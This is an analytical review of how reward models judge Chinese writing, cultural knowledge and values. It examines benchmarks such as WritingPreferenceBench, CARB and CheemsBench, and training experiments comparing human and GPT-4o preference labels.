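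## Tests of literary taste, cultural knowledge and social values

When two Chinese stories or advertisements are both free of mistakes, classifier reward models agree with trained readers on which is better about 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. They do much better at recognising facts about Chinese customs, where questions have a right answer. Social values are harder to test, partly because researchers must first decide whose values count as correct.

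### Taking the mistakes out

In mathematics or code, a reward model can be accurate just by spotting errors. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Beyond Correctness* with WritingPreferenceBench, a test of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts. They wanted both texts in a pair to be grammatical, accurate and about equally long, so that the texts would differ only in the quality of the writing.

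Two creative-writing teachers outlined prompts in 51 categories, which range from apology letters and slogans to wuxia (martial-arts fiction) and internet humour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines, and the teachers checked the results and adapted the Chinese prompts to Mandarin writing conventions. One published prompt is for a modern poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator that no longer cools and is now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models then wrote five texts for every prompt, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for serious errors or for not following the prompt.

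Seven native speakers of Mandarin, each with eight hours of training, scored the Chinese texts from 0 to 3. A text got 3 if it was original and good enough to publish, 2 if it was competent but predictable, 1 if it was formulaic and 0 if it was unusable. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. The chosen Chinese texts averaged 2.56 and the rejected ones 1.12.

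That gap covers almost half the scale. Close comparisons could explain some of the low scores on Wen and colleagues' CheemsBench, but a reward model that fails here is missing a difference that trained readers found large. The drawback of such a wide gap is that some of the rejected texts may have faults that most readers would call errors rather than matters of taste. Under the guidelines, texts with awkward vocabulary, a rigid template or even the wrong language score 1.

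The match in length is loose too, although *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs to test language models as judges, describes the two texts in each pair as matched. Over the whole test, the chosen Chinese texts are on average 28% longer than the rejected ones, and the chosen English texts 73% longer. A few very long texts raise these averages, but the medians still differ by 10% and 21%. Always picking the longer text might therefore beat guessing, particularly in English. Ying and colleagues don't report how accurate that rule would be.

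### Scores on Chinese writing

The paper's summary gives 52.7% for classifier reward models, 53.9% for general language models acting as judges, and 81.8% for generative reward models that reason before giving a verdict. The last figure is misleading because it is one model's score in English. The full results work out as follows:

| Kind of model | Models tested | Chinese average | Chinese range | English average |
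|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reward models | 4 | 53.1% | 51.2–55.6% | 52.3% |
| General language models as judges | 14 | 52.0% | 42.0–62.7% | 55.5% |
| Generative reward models that reason | 3 | 62.1% | 50.3–73.3% | 67.0% |

Random guessing on 600 pairs usually scores between 46% and 54%. RM-Mistral-7B is the only classifier above that range, at 55.6%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, one of the best outside models on CheemsBench, scores 51.2%.

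Four classifiers are a small sample, and one of them, Nvidia's AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics. Its weak judgement of fiction reveals little about models trained on ordinary conversation. Its published English scores are identical to those of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B in every genre but one, though the two models' Chinese scores differ. The duplication looks like a copying error, so the English average for classifiers is unreliable.

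Ying and colleagues suggest that judging taste may require written reasoning, but their results only partly support this. The three generative reward models all belong to the RM-R1 series and reason before giving a verdict. In Chinese, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scores 73.3%, while the same-sized RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B scores 50.3%. OpenAI's o3, a general model built for reasoning, scores 42.0%. The researchers also found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy among the judges. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require training a classifier from Qwen2.5-7B on the pairs that RM-R1 learned from and comparing it with RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B.

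### When every judge picks the other advertisement

Averages over all genres hide a striking pattern in the Chinese results:

| Genre | Pairs | Four classifiers | RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Fourteen judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 184 | 54.1% | 86.4% | 65.7% |
| Functional documents | 120 | 56.3% | 69.1% | 46.5% |
| Humour | 109 | 49.3% | 67.9% | 45.3% |
| Promotional writing | 105 | 48.8% | 56.1% | 37.5% |
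| Non-fiction | 47 | 59.0% | 78.7% | 61.2% |

The pair counts are inferred from the published percentages. The judges' percentages fit slightly different counts, such as 118 promotional pairs and 172 fiction pairs, so the researchers seem to have sorted some prompts differently for the two sets of results.

All fourteen judges, which come from Chinese and American developers, score below 50% on Chinese promotional writing, a genre that includes advertisements, speeches and social media posts. The lowest, o3, agrees with the annotators on 28% of pairs. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the judges mostly pick the text that the annotators liked less. In English, twelve of the fourteen score above 50% on promotional writing, and their average is 59.6%.

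Formatting may be part of the cause, because annotators were instructed to mark down rigid templates, such as a subheading on every paragraph, and language models often write that way. But the English annotators used the same guidelines, so formatting can explain the pattern only if the Chinese texts were more formulaic or the Chinese annotators were stricter. Whatever the cause, a developer who used these judges to label Chinese advertisements would train a reward model to prefer roughly the opposite of what these readers like.

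The poetry results deserve less attention than Ying and colleagues give them. They describe the swings between genres as catastrophic and cite AceMath-7B's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. The percentages fit a set of only 11 poetry pairs, of which AceMath-7B got 2 right and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, at 81.8%, got 9. Random guessing would score as low as AceMath-7B about 3% of the time, and a few such results are likely among dozens of genre scores. The scores for scripts (11 pairs) and role-play (13 pairs) have the same problem.

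### Recognising the right culture's answer

A reward model trained mainly on English speakers' choices may not have learned the correct answers to questions about Chinese etiquette. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) test such knowledge with CARB, a set of 8,576 prompts on ten cultures, each identified by its language. For each prompt, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%.

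The Chinese part has 800 prompts: 208 on customs and everyday knowledge, 200 on idioms, 200 on safety and 192 on values. For the questions on customs, the researchers took English statements from the Cultural Atlas (a website about national customs) and MANGO (a dataset of cultural assertions). GPT-4o turned the statements into questions and translated them. Strong language models then wrote the correct answers using the relevant statement. To get wrong answers, the researchers gave language models a statement about a different culture, such as an American or Mexican custom for a question about China. Paid students checked the prompts, and the researchers dropped any that two weak models both answered correctly.

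In one Chinese example, the question is 以下说法哪些是真实的？ ("Which of the following statements are true?"), and each candidate answer is a statement about etiquette. The correct answer is that tipping seems demeaning, because a tip is what a superior gives an inferior. In two of the wrong answers, tipping is described as a normal way to thank staff. The third wrong answer is that hosts routinely give departing guests a small present.

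In this example, a model that applies American habits to China will fail, as it should. But a reader whose relatives always send guests home with a gift might reasonably accept the third answer. The question also refers to a list without supplying one, which a real user is unlikely to do. CARB's prompts are in Chinese, but many of its facts about China come from descriptions written in English, so it falls somewhere between a translated test and a native one.

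The answer key is also not reliable enough for differences of two or three points between models to mean much. Annotators checked a sample of 200 prompts per culture, and Zhang and colleagues write in the main text that agreement exceeded 80%. Their appendix gives 81.1% agreement on whether the rejected answers were wrong, but 72.5% on whether the chosen answers were culturally appropriate. When GPT-4 checked the whole test, the figure for chosen answers was 65.1%.

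### Who does well in Chinese

| Model | Kind | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | generative | 81.4% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | generative | 80.7% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | generative | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | generative | 78.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | generative | 76.4% | 69.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | classifier | 74.9% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o | generative | 73.6% | 70.2% |
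| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | classifier | 71.9% | 77.5% |

The generative models in the table, all general language models, score higher in Chinese than in English, while the two classifiers score higher in English. The prompts differ between languages, so this does not show that Chinese culture is easier to learn than English-speaking cultures. But both kinds of model faced the same prompts, and the classifiers still have a relative advantage in English. Zhang and colleagues trace part of this to the English questions on language use, where the generative models had trouble choosing between candidate answers that were all good and differed only in small points of politeness.

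Three models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek lead the Chinese column. Knowledge of China is the obvious explanation, but Qwen3-235B also wrote some of the answers in CARB and may have benefited from recognising its own style.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has taken enough tests to show how accuracy changes with the kind of judgement. The last column rescales each score so that guessing is 0% and perfection is 100%:

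| Test | Score | Guessing | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, English | 93.8% | 50% | 88% |
| M-RewardBench, translated into Chinese | 91.1% | 50% | 82% |
| CARB, Chinese | 74.9% | 25% | 67% |
| CheemsBench, public prompts | 75.4% | 50% | 51% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese | 51.2% | 50% | 2% |

The tests differ in format as well as subject, and scores on a four-way choice aren't strictly comparable with scores on pairs. But the fall from 88% to 2% is too large for format to explain. The translated score, reported by Zhang and colleagues, suggests that this model handles Chinese well. The model also has a fair amount of information about Chinese customs, but almost none about which text in these writing pairs Chinese readers would prefer.

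A reward model that judges writing well can still do worse on cultural knowledge than the general model it was built from. RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B, apparently the same model that scored 73.3% on Chinese writing, scores 62.3% on the Chinese part of CARB, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the general model it started from, scores 70.6%. RM-R1 was trained to compare two answers, so having to choose among four on CARB may account for some of the drop.

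CARB's overall score combines very different skills. Most models did best on safety, with scores around 80%, and worst on values. The safety prompts are offensive texts, and the correct response is to decline to join in. In the published Spanish example, this means scolding the user for swearing, which would be just as safe a reply in China. The safety portion, a quarter of the Chinese score, may therefore reflect general safety training more than knowledge of China.

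### Altering one answer four ways

A reward model could pass CARB by favoring the answer that mentions China. To find out what affects the scores, Zhang and colleagues took 100 questions on customs from each of the Chinese, Arabic and Spanish parts and altered the correct answers in four ways. In their Chinese example, the answer describes a collectivist society that values harmony and strong families.

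| Alteration | Result in the Chinese example |
|---|---|
| Change the cultural concept | The answer now claims that the Chinese value individualism and personal space |
| Remove the culture's name | 中国人 ("Chinese people") becomes 人们 ("people") |
| Change the language | The same answer appears in Spanish |
| Rephrase | The same points appear in different words |

The researchers argue that only the first alteration should change the score much, because only it changes what the answer claims about the culture. They tested five classifiers and five generative models. Scores from the best of these classifiers on CARB, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and from the two best generative models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, changed most when the concept changed and much less under the other alterations. In the weaker models, surface changes affected the score more than a change in what the answer claimed.

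The Skywork classifier was trained only on English preference data, so its sensitivity to Chinese cultural content probably comes from its base model's training on ordinary text. A reward model may therefore be able to recognise Chinese customs without any Chinese preference pairs, though predicting which of two accurate answers a Chinese reader would prefer is a different ability.

Two of the supposedly superficial alterations also make the answer worse. A Spanish reply to a question asked in Chinese deserves a low score, and removing the word "Chinese" from an answer about China makes it vaguer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both points, but argue that a good reward model should still respond more strongly to the change of concept. Rephrasing, the cleanest of the four tests, had the least effect on scores.

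For the generative models, the researchers used the log probability that each model gives to the answer after reading the question, rather than the model's verdict. On questions about customs, this measure has a rank correlation of 0.69 with ordinary verdicts, where 1 would mean the same order. But Spanish text is an unlikely continuation of a Chinese question, even when it is accurate. Razin and colleagues' implicit reward models were sensitive to wording for a similar reason. The weaker generative models may therefore judge less superficially than this measure suggests.

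The example also presents a generalisation as a fact. Many people in China would recognise the collectivist description, but a young office worker in Shenzhen might find the individualist version closer to her own life. A model that gives the individualist version a much lower score has learned the standard description of Chinese culture, but not necessarily what Chinese readers believe about themselves.

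### The same answer in ten languages

Gureja and colleagues translated both prompts and answers to see whether a model's choices changed. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the prompt in its original language and translated only the answer, using 100 questions on customs per language. They calculated consistency as

consistency = e^(−k·|Δ|),

where Δ is the difference between the answer's score in the prompt's language and its score in another language, and k sets how quickly consistency falls as that difference grows. Identical scores give 1.

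Consistency varied widely between models and prompt languages, and the more accurate classifiers were generally more consistent. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was fairly consistent when the prompt was in Chinese. The next two, GRM-Llama3-8B and GRM-Gemma2-2B, were biased towards English. A reward model that scores English answers too highly would do little to stop a policy from switching to English when it answers Chinese prompts.

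Comparing the models by this formula is risky, however, because its result also depends on how spread out a model's scores are. Suppose k is 1 and translating an answer changes its score by 0.5, which gives a consistency of 0.61. For another model that ranks every answer in the same order but gives scores twice as large, the change would be 1 and the consistency 0.37. A fair comparison would adjust k to each model's range of scores.

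### A survey answer as the correct answer

CARB's questions on values come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as family, religion and science. GPT-4o translated the questions from English. The published example is Japanese. Its prompt tells the model to play a Japanese person and rate from 1 to 10 how far it agrees that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The correct answer supports a rating of about 8, the figure recorded for a group of 1,353 Japanese respondents. The three wrong answers are complaints about modern technology, and two of them give a rating of 1.

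The test checks whether a reward model gives the highest score to the answer that matches a national figure, so a model can do well if it has learned the survey results. No one in Japan chose between these four answers, and a retired teacher in Osaka who distrusts smartphones could sincerely give any of the three counted as wrong. If 8 is an average, everybody may have answered 8, or half may have answered 10 and the other half 6. The Chinese questions come from the same source, so Chinese respondents influence CARB, but only through a single figure for the country.

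*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much variation within a culture such a figure leaves out. Yao, Hwang and colleagues gave a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as conformity and self-direction, to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 from each. The participants in China came from different regions. Demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, almost as much as whole cultures did (0.354).

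Part of the first figure must be sampling noise, since dividing 150 people by age or region leaves small groups. But Yao and colleagues also took random samples of participants from the same culture, and these were closer to the full group than the age and regional groups were. A reward model that matched the Chinese average perfectly could therefore still be wrong about many Chinese users, in ways related to their age or region.

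The researchers also had participants describe both their own values and the values they believed their community held. The two descriptions were similar but not the same. In nearly all the cultures, language models simulating participants came closer to the perceived community values than to people's own. The models also matched adults under 45 better than older ones. The study didn't test reward models, but developers who use language models to imitate Chinese annotators could expect the same biases in their labels.

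### Giving the model a person's values

A developer could avoid relying on the national average by giving the reward model information about the individual user's values. These values would then be part of the model's input instead of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested in *EVALUESTEER* whether reward models can use such information. From the World Values Survey responses of about 94,000 people, they selected 18 combinations of values, such as religious and materialist. They combined these with 16 sets of style preferences, covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, to make 288 user profiles.

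GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that differed in values, style or both, and each reward model had to choose the one that suited the profile. All 165,888 comparisons come from 24 conversations, so they cover a narrow range of subjects.

The best of the six models tested was only about 75% accurate when it was given a user's whole profile, which included around 200 statements about values. Accuracy rose above 99% when the researchers supplied only the relevant preferences, partly because they had kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly under that condition. The gap still shows that the models had trouble finding the few relevant facts in a long profile.

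When one answer fit the user's values and the other fit the user's preferred style, the models tended to choose the one that fit the style. For a traditional user who likes brief answers, for example, they would tend to choose a brief secular answer over a long traditional one. Without a user profile, they leaned towards secular values and long, confident answers.

The World Values Survey includes respondents in China, but the 18 profiles represent combinations of values rather than countries. The results therefore can't show whether reward models adapt better or worse to Chinese users than to others.

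General values predict specific choices poorly, which would limit even a model that used profiles perfectly. Yao and colleagues had participants rank the values that mattered in realistic situations, then used each person's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaged over the four cultures, participants ranked conformity above self-direction in questions of law and social justice, but far below it in decisions about their own lives. A profile that describes a user in Chengdu as traditional would therefore help little in choosing between two replies about whether to quit a job.

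Ordinary preference pairs don't record these priorities either. Yao and colleagues examined conversations from PRISM, in which people from diverse backgrounds talked to chatbots about values or controversial subjects and explained which answers they preferred. A language model sorted the explanations and found that only 11.4% mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. Choosing pairs with more contrasting values would not necessarily help. Across four groups of pairs, ordered from the most similar values to the most different, the share of explanations that mentioned values was 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%.

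People can agree on an answer for different reasons. In Yao and colleagues' data, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean stressed accuracy while the Chinese participant stressed public safety and social order. If they had compared the same two answers, they might have produced identical preference pairs, yet they might well disagree about a report that was accurate but likely to cause unrest.

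## Experiments that change the training data or the base model

Published reward models differ in base model, prompts, answers and labels all at once, so you can't tell from their test scores which of these matters most. A few teams have changed one of these while keeping the others the same or nearly the same. In the most informative Chinese experiment, a reward model trained on about 38,000 human comparisons was better than one trained on 332,000 comparisons by GPT-4o.

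### Human labels and GPT-4o's labels

Wen and colleagues trained six reward models from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with the same loss and nearly the same settings. They changed only which part of CheemsPreference they used and how they cleaned it. The overall score averages pairwise accuracy and exact match over the two kinds of prompt in CheemsBench.

| Training labels | RewardBench (English) | CheemsBench, public prompts | CheemsBench, users' prompts | Overall |
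|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 89.7% | 85.2% | 82.3% | 0.647 |
| GPT-4o, raw | 82.2% | 77.8% | 74.3% | 0.549 |
| GPT-4o, balanced by length | 86.5% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 0.571 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 90.9% | 83.7% | 82.1% | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o, filtered and balanced | 91.7% | 83.7% | 82.6% | 0.634 |
| Human plus filtered and balanced GPT-4o | 91.9% | 85.7% | 83.2% | 0.657 |

GPT-4o's raw labels led to an error rate of 22.2% on public prompts, compared with 14.8% for the human labels, even though GPT-4o's labels covered 27,861 prompts and the human labels covered only 3,260.

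The human labels and CheemsBench share an annotation procedure, which must account for some of the labels' advantage and also helped CheemsRM. GPT-4o's labels could suit other Chinese readers just as well and still do worse on CheemsBench.

The English scores suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. RewardBench's labels didn't come from Wen and colleagues' annotators, yet training on the human labels gave 89.7% accuracy on it, compared with 82.2% for the raw GPT-4o labels. Wen and colleagues write that the human labels did poorly on RewardBench, probably because there were so few of them, but their table shows this only in comparison with GPT-4o labels that had passed through a filter built from human labels. The most likely reason the raw labels did worse on both tests is that many of them are wrong. GPT-4o's labels for the CheemsBench answers often contradicted each other, and much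 the same language models wrote the training answers.

Each row in the table is a single training run, so differences of a point or less deserve little weight. The researchers trained for two passes through the human labels because that gave the best results. If they measured those results on CheemsBench, the human-label row has a slight advantage.

### How human labels can clean up machine labels

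The filter recovered about 85% of the gap between the raw GPT-4o labels and the human ones. It works like this:

1. Annotators rank the answers to a small set of prompts.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those rankings.
3. GPT-4o compares every pair of answers to each prompt in the large set. Five answers make ten pairs.
4. The reward model from step 2 scores the same answers, and the researchers use its scores to discard GPT-4o's verdicts until no contradictions remain.
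5. The researchers train a new reward model on the verdicts that are left.

Wen and colleagues don't state the rule in step 4. The simplest rule that fits their description keeps a verdict only if the reward model also gives the higher score to the answer GPT-4o preferred.

In an invented example, a parent asks 孩子不肯写作业，怎么跟他说？ ("My child won't do his homework. How should I talk to him?"). Answer A suggests a few calm sentences to say, B lectures the parent on the value of study, and C summarises ten theories of motivation. GPT-4o prefers A to B and B to C, but then prefers C to A, perhaps because C looks thorough. The human-trained reward model scores A at 1.1, B at 0.2 and C at −0.4. These scores match the first two preferences but not the third, so the researchers drop the third and the order becomes A, B, C. This rule removes every such cycle because the scores rank all the answers in a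 single order. The procedure for CheemsBench would have treated the three answers as tied.

Keeping only the pairs on which two imperfect judges agree should make the labels more accurate, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose GPT-4o is right on 73% of pairs and the human-trained reward model on 85%, close to their results on CheemsBench's public prompts, and that their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 62% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so the filter keeps about two thirds of the verdicts, and 94% of those are correct. In practice the two will share some mistakes, such as favoring confident prose, and the filter can't catch those. It also discards the pairs on which the judges disagree, which are likely to include the close calls that are most important for a reward model to learn.

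Balancing the pairs by length helped much less. On its own, it raised the overall score from 0.549 to 0.571, but it added only 0.002 when applied after filtering. The filter had probably already removed most of the verdicts in which GPT-4o chose an answer just because it was longer.

It isn't clear how much GPT-4o contributed to the final result. Under the simple rule, every surviving label is one that the human-trained reward model would also have given, so the new model may mostly be learning to reproduce that model's labels on more prompts. Wen and colleagues could check this by using the human-trained model alone to label all 27,861 prompts and training on the result. If the score stayed near 0.632, GPT-4o's labels would have added little or nothing.

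Adding the cleaned GPT-4o labels to the human ones raised the overall score from 0.647 to 0.657 and the English score from 89.7% to 91.9%. The extra prompts evidently help on unfamiliar material. But nearly all of the model's ability to predict these Chinese annotators came from the first 3,260 prompts, so a developer with a limited budget would do well to pay for those first.

### English data on a Chinese test

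Wen and colleagues also trained reward models on 13 public preference datasets, again starting from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and tested them on CheemsBench. The table shows some of these datasets alongside the two parts of CheemsPreference. The sizes of the public datasets come from a list by Wu and colleagues and may not match the versions Wen and colleagues used.

| Training data | Language | Pairs | Public prompts | Users' prompts |
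|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheemsPreference, human labels | Chinese | 38,000 | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| CheemsPreference, raw GPT-4o labels | Chinese | 332,000 | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| UltraFeedback | English | 64,000 | 76.8% | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | English | 161,000 | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | mostly English | 55,000 | 74.5% | 71.8% |
| Huozi | Chinese | 16,000 | 72.8% | 68.2% |
| HH-RLHF-CN | Chinese translation | 344,000 | 70.4% | 64.6% |
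| Zhihu | Chinese | 3,000 | 46.3% | 48.7% |

The best English dataset beat the best of the older Chinese ones by 4 points on public prompts and nearly 7 on users' prompts. Training on the older Chinese data seems to bring little benefit. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judging the answers directly with no preference training, scored 73.4% on public prompts and 67.8% on users' prompts, and a reward model trained on Huozi, one of the older Chinese datasets, only matched those scores.

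Dataset size explains little of this. HH-RLHF-CN is about twenty times as large as Huozi and did worse, while a set of 38,000 careful human comparisons did better than all the others. A dataset can still be too small or too narrow. Zhihu's 3,000 pairs left the reward model less accurate than chance on public prompts, and an English dataset of mathematical preferences led to accuracies of only 56.6% and 50.2%. Coming from a forum doesn't by itself explain Zhihu's poor result, because the mathematics section of Stack Exchange, an English question-and-answer site, led to 74.9% and 71.9%.

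The comparison that comes closest to testing the effect of language is between Anthropic's HH-RLHF and its Chinese translation, which keeps the original labels. Training on the translation gave worse results, by 5 points on public prompts and 9 on users' prompts, even though it matched the language of the test. The simplest explanation is that translation spoiled some of the answers. However, the listed sizes differ, so the two datasets probably don't contain exactly the same pairs.

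Comparing UltraFeedback with the raw GPT-4o labels also suggests that, with this base model, switching from English to Chinese text makes almost no difference when language models supply the labels. UltraFeedback is in English and the GPT-4o-labeled data is in Chinese, but the resulting reward models score within about a point of each other on CheemsBench. Replacing GPT-4o with Chinese annotators added about 8 points.

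Human labels don't always bring that gain. People also chose the preferred answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and both datasets did slightly worse than the machine-labelled UltraFeedback. Unlike those two datasets, CheemsPreference used Chinese annotators who had plenty of time, could look up facts and followed the guidelines also used for the test. The experiments don't separate the effects of these differences. Having the same annotators label a sample of UltraFeedback's English pairs would help separate them, because it would change the annotators but not the text.

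Preferences learned in Chinese also transferred to English. A reward model trained on the human-labelled part of CheemsPreference scored 89.7% on RewardBench, within 5 points of the leading English reward models of 2024. On CheemsBench's public prompts, every model trained on an English dataset scored more than 8 points below the one trained on the human Chinese labels. This difference may come from the benchmarks rather than from Chinese labels being inherently more transferable. RewardBench depends more on spotting errors and CheemsBench more on what its annotators liked, and judgements about errors should transfer better between languages.

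All these results rely on a large base model that already handles Chinese well. A smaller or more English-centred model might gain less from English preference data when judging Chinese answers, since it would have to learn some Chinese as well as the preferences.

### The case for machine labels

Wu and colleagues are more optimistic about synthetic labels. They used DPO to train five language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on COIG-P, their set of a million machine-labelled Chinese pairs. They then tested the models on AlignBench, a set of Chinese questions for which GPT-4o scores each answer from 1 to 10.

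| Language model | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.90 | 6.02 | 2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 5.35 | 5.47 | 2% |
| Infinity-Instruct, Mistral 7B | 3.73 | 3.98 | 7% |
| Infinity-Instruct, Qwen2 7B | 4.96 | 5.37 | 8% |
| Infinity-Instruct, Llama 3 8B | 3.83 | 4.30 | 12% |

All five models improved, and the weaker ones gained most. Infinity-Instruct's developers had already trained three of the models on that public collection of instructions and answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the strongest model, improved at reasoning, writing and role-play, but its score for advanced Chinese understanding fell from 5.86 to 5.74 and its score for professional knowledge fell from 6.01 to 5.87.

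These gains are hard to interpret because GPT-4o judged the test and was also one of the eight models that scored the training answers and one of the fifteen that wrote them. A policy trained on COIG-P might score higher partly because its answers have moved closer to what GPT-4o prefers. The other seven scorers reduce this effect, and a proof's correctness does not depend on who marks it. Even so, the test measured agreement with GPT-4o, while Wen and colleagues measured agreement with Chinese annotators, so both results could be right.

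They also trained different things. Wen and colleagues trained classifier reward models with 72 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues used DPO to train much smaller policies. Both teams tried the same four older Chinese datasets, and the results hardly match:

| Dataset | Reward model's accuracy on CheemsBench, public prompts | Policy's score on AlignBench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 73.4% | 4.96 |
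| Huozi | 72.8% | 4.75 |
| Kyara | 70.5% | 5.11 |
| HH-RLHF-CN | 70.4% | 3.79 |
| Zhihu | 46.3% | 4.75 |

Wu and colleagues list Kyara as ZAKE. The link in the first version of their paper leads to a Kyara dataset, apparently from the same source that Wen and colleagues used. Kyara was second to Huozi as training data for a reward model, but it was the only one of the four datasets that improved a policy. The reward model trained on Zhihu was useless, but Zhihu lowered the policy's score no more than Huozi did. HH-RLHF-CN harmed the policy most, although its reward model was right on 70% of pairs.

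DPO trains the policy directly, which may account for part of the mismatch. A classifier reward model only has to learn which of two answers is better, so it can learn something from a pair of mediocre answers. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. If both are short or stilted, the policy's answers can become so too, even when the label is right. The same mechanism might explain the lowest score in the experiment, 3.54 after training on CValues, whose pairs concern safety and responsibility. A policy trained to be careful in every answer would do badly on AlignBench's mathematics and writing questions. The AlignBench scores are therefore poor evidence of a dataset's label quality.

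COIG-P did better than all of these, though probably by less than Wu and colleagues report. In their comparison of datasets, it scores 5.47 with the Infinity-Instruct Qwen2 model. But the row containing that score is identical to the one for Qwen2-7B-Instruct in their main results, where the Infinity-Instruct model scores 5.37. The lower figure, which is probably correct, is still well above Kyara's 5.11.

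### Where COIG-P's gains come from

Wu and colleagues next trained the same model on one subject at a time. Chat provides 70% of COIG-P's pairs, but training on chat alone left the overall score almost unchanged, at 4.97 compared with 4.96 before. Training only on the roughly 34,000 novel-continuation pairs raised it to 5.29, the highest score for any single subject. Training on mathematics, code, logic or role-play alone lowered it.

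Training on the novels also raised the model's mathematics score from 4.65 to 5.74, whereas training on 156,000 mathematics pairs raised it only to 4.78. Wu and colleagues suggest that better command of language improves reasoning. Alternatively, the model may have learned from the novels to write longer or fuller answers, which GPT-4o scored more generously. Comparing the answers' lengths before and after training would be an easy way to check. Until someone does so, the improvement on AlignBench is weak evidence that the model has learned what Chinese readers prefer in a conversation, since the chat pairs contributed so little to it.

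The researchers also varied the minimum score gap a pair needed to enter the training set. According to the first version of the paper, they used 1,000 questions for this test. Performance rose as the minimum increased to two points and then declined, so the best results came from excluding the noisiest labels without keeping only the most obvious contrasts. A higher minimum also leaves fewer pairs, which may explain some of the decline.

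Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o and CRM, their own 8-billion-parameter reward model, to select training pairs, then trained a policy on each selection. CRM had judged 69.7% of pairs correctly on their CRBench and GPT-4o 86.7%, but the resulting policies scored 5.26 and 5.32. The researchers caution that with answers to only about 1,000 questions, large differences were unlikely. If the result holds on a larger scale, a reward model that takes little compute to run may be accurate enough for sorting training data, where many of the pairs differ widely in quality. In the first version of the paper, they report that CRM scored 430,000 samples in 40 hours of processor time.

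The two teams agree that fresh machine labels are better than most of the older Chinese data. A reward model trained on Wen and colleagues' raw GPT-4o labels scored 77.8% on public prompts, 5 points above one trained on Huozi. The teams disagree about whether machine labels can replace careful human ones. Only Wen and colleagues compared the two, and they found that machine labels fell short until human labels helped to clean them. Training Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a reward model on COIG-P and testing it on CheemsBench would allow a direct comparison of the two teams' datasets.

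### Rewarding a model for useful criteria

Training data can also teach a generative reward model how to reason about its verdicts. Zhang and colleagues, who built the CARB test of cultural knowledge, tried this with a method called Think-as-Locals, in which the model lists criteria suited to the culture in question before it chooses between two answers. For a question about visiting a Chinese family, one criterion might be whether the advice fits local customs about gifts.

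Ordinary preference pairs contain no such criteria, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing good ones. The reward has two parts. The first is +1 if the final verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The second measures how much the written criteria help the model to reach the right verdict:

second part = P(correct verdict, after writing the criteria) − P(correct verdict, with no criteria).

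If the model gives the correct verdict a probability of 60% when it answers immediately and 85% after writing its criteria, the second part is 0.25. Criteria that make the correct verdict less likely get a negative value.

For each pair, the model writes several judgements. Training makes those with above-average reward for the group more likely and the others less likely. On an easy pair every verdict may be correct, so the first part of the reward is the same for all and only the second part can distinguish good criteria from useless ones. Removing the first part reduced accuracy the most, while removing the second made the length of the model's output more erratic.

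The second part, which Zhang and colleagues call a measure of "appropriateness", rewards criteria that lead this particular model to the labelled answer. The name overstates what this part measures, because the reward would be just as high if a Chinese reader found the criteria clichéd or irrelevant.

The scores below are averages over the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of each test, so they don't show how much the Chinese scores improved.

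| Model | CARB | M-RewardBench (translated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 62.6% | 77.1% |
| Think-as-Locals, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B, as released | 54.6% | 77.8% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B, retrained on the same data | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.0% | 92.3% |

The new 7-billion-parameter model beat Qwen3-235B on CARB but remained far behind on the translated general test. But RM-R1, another model that reasons before judging, rose by 21 points when the researchers retrained it on their own data, so the method itself can account for only the remaining 3 points.

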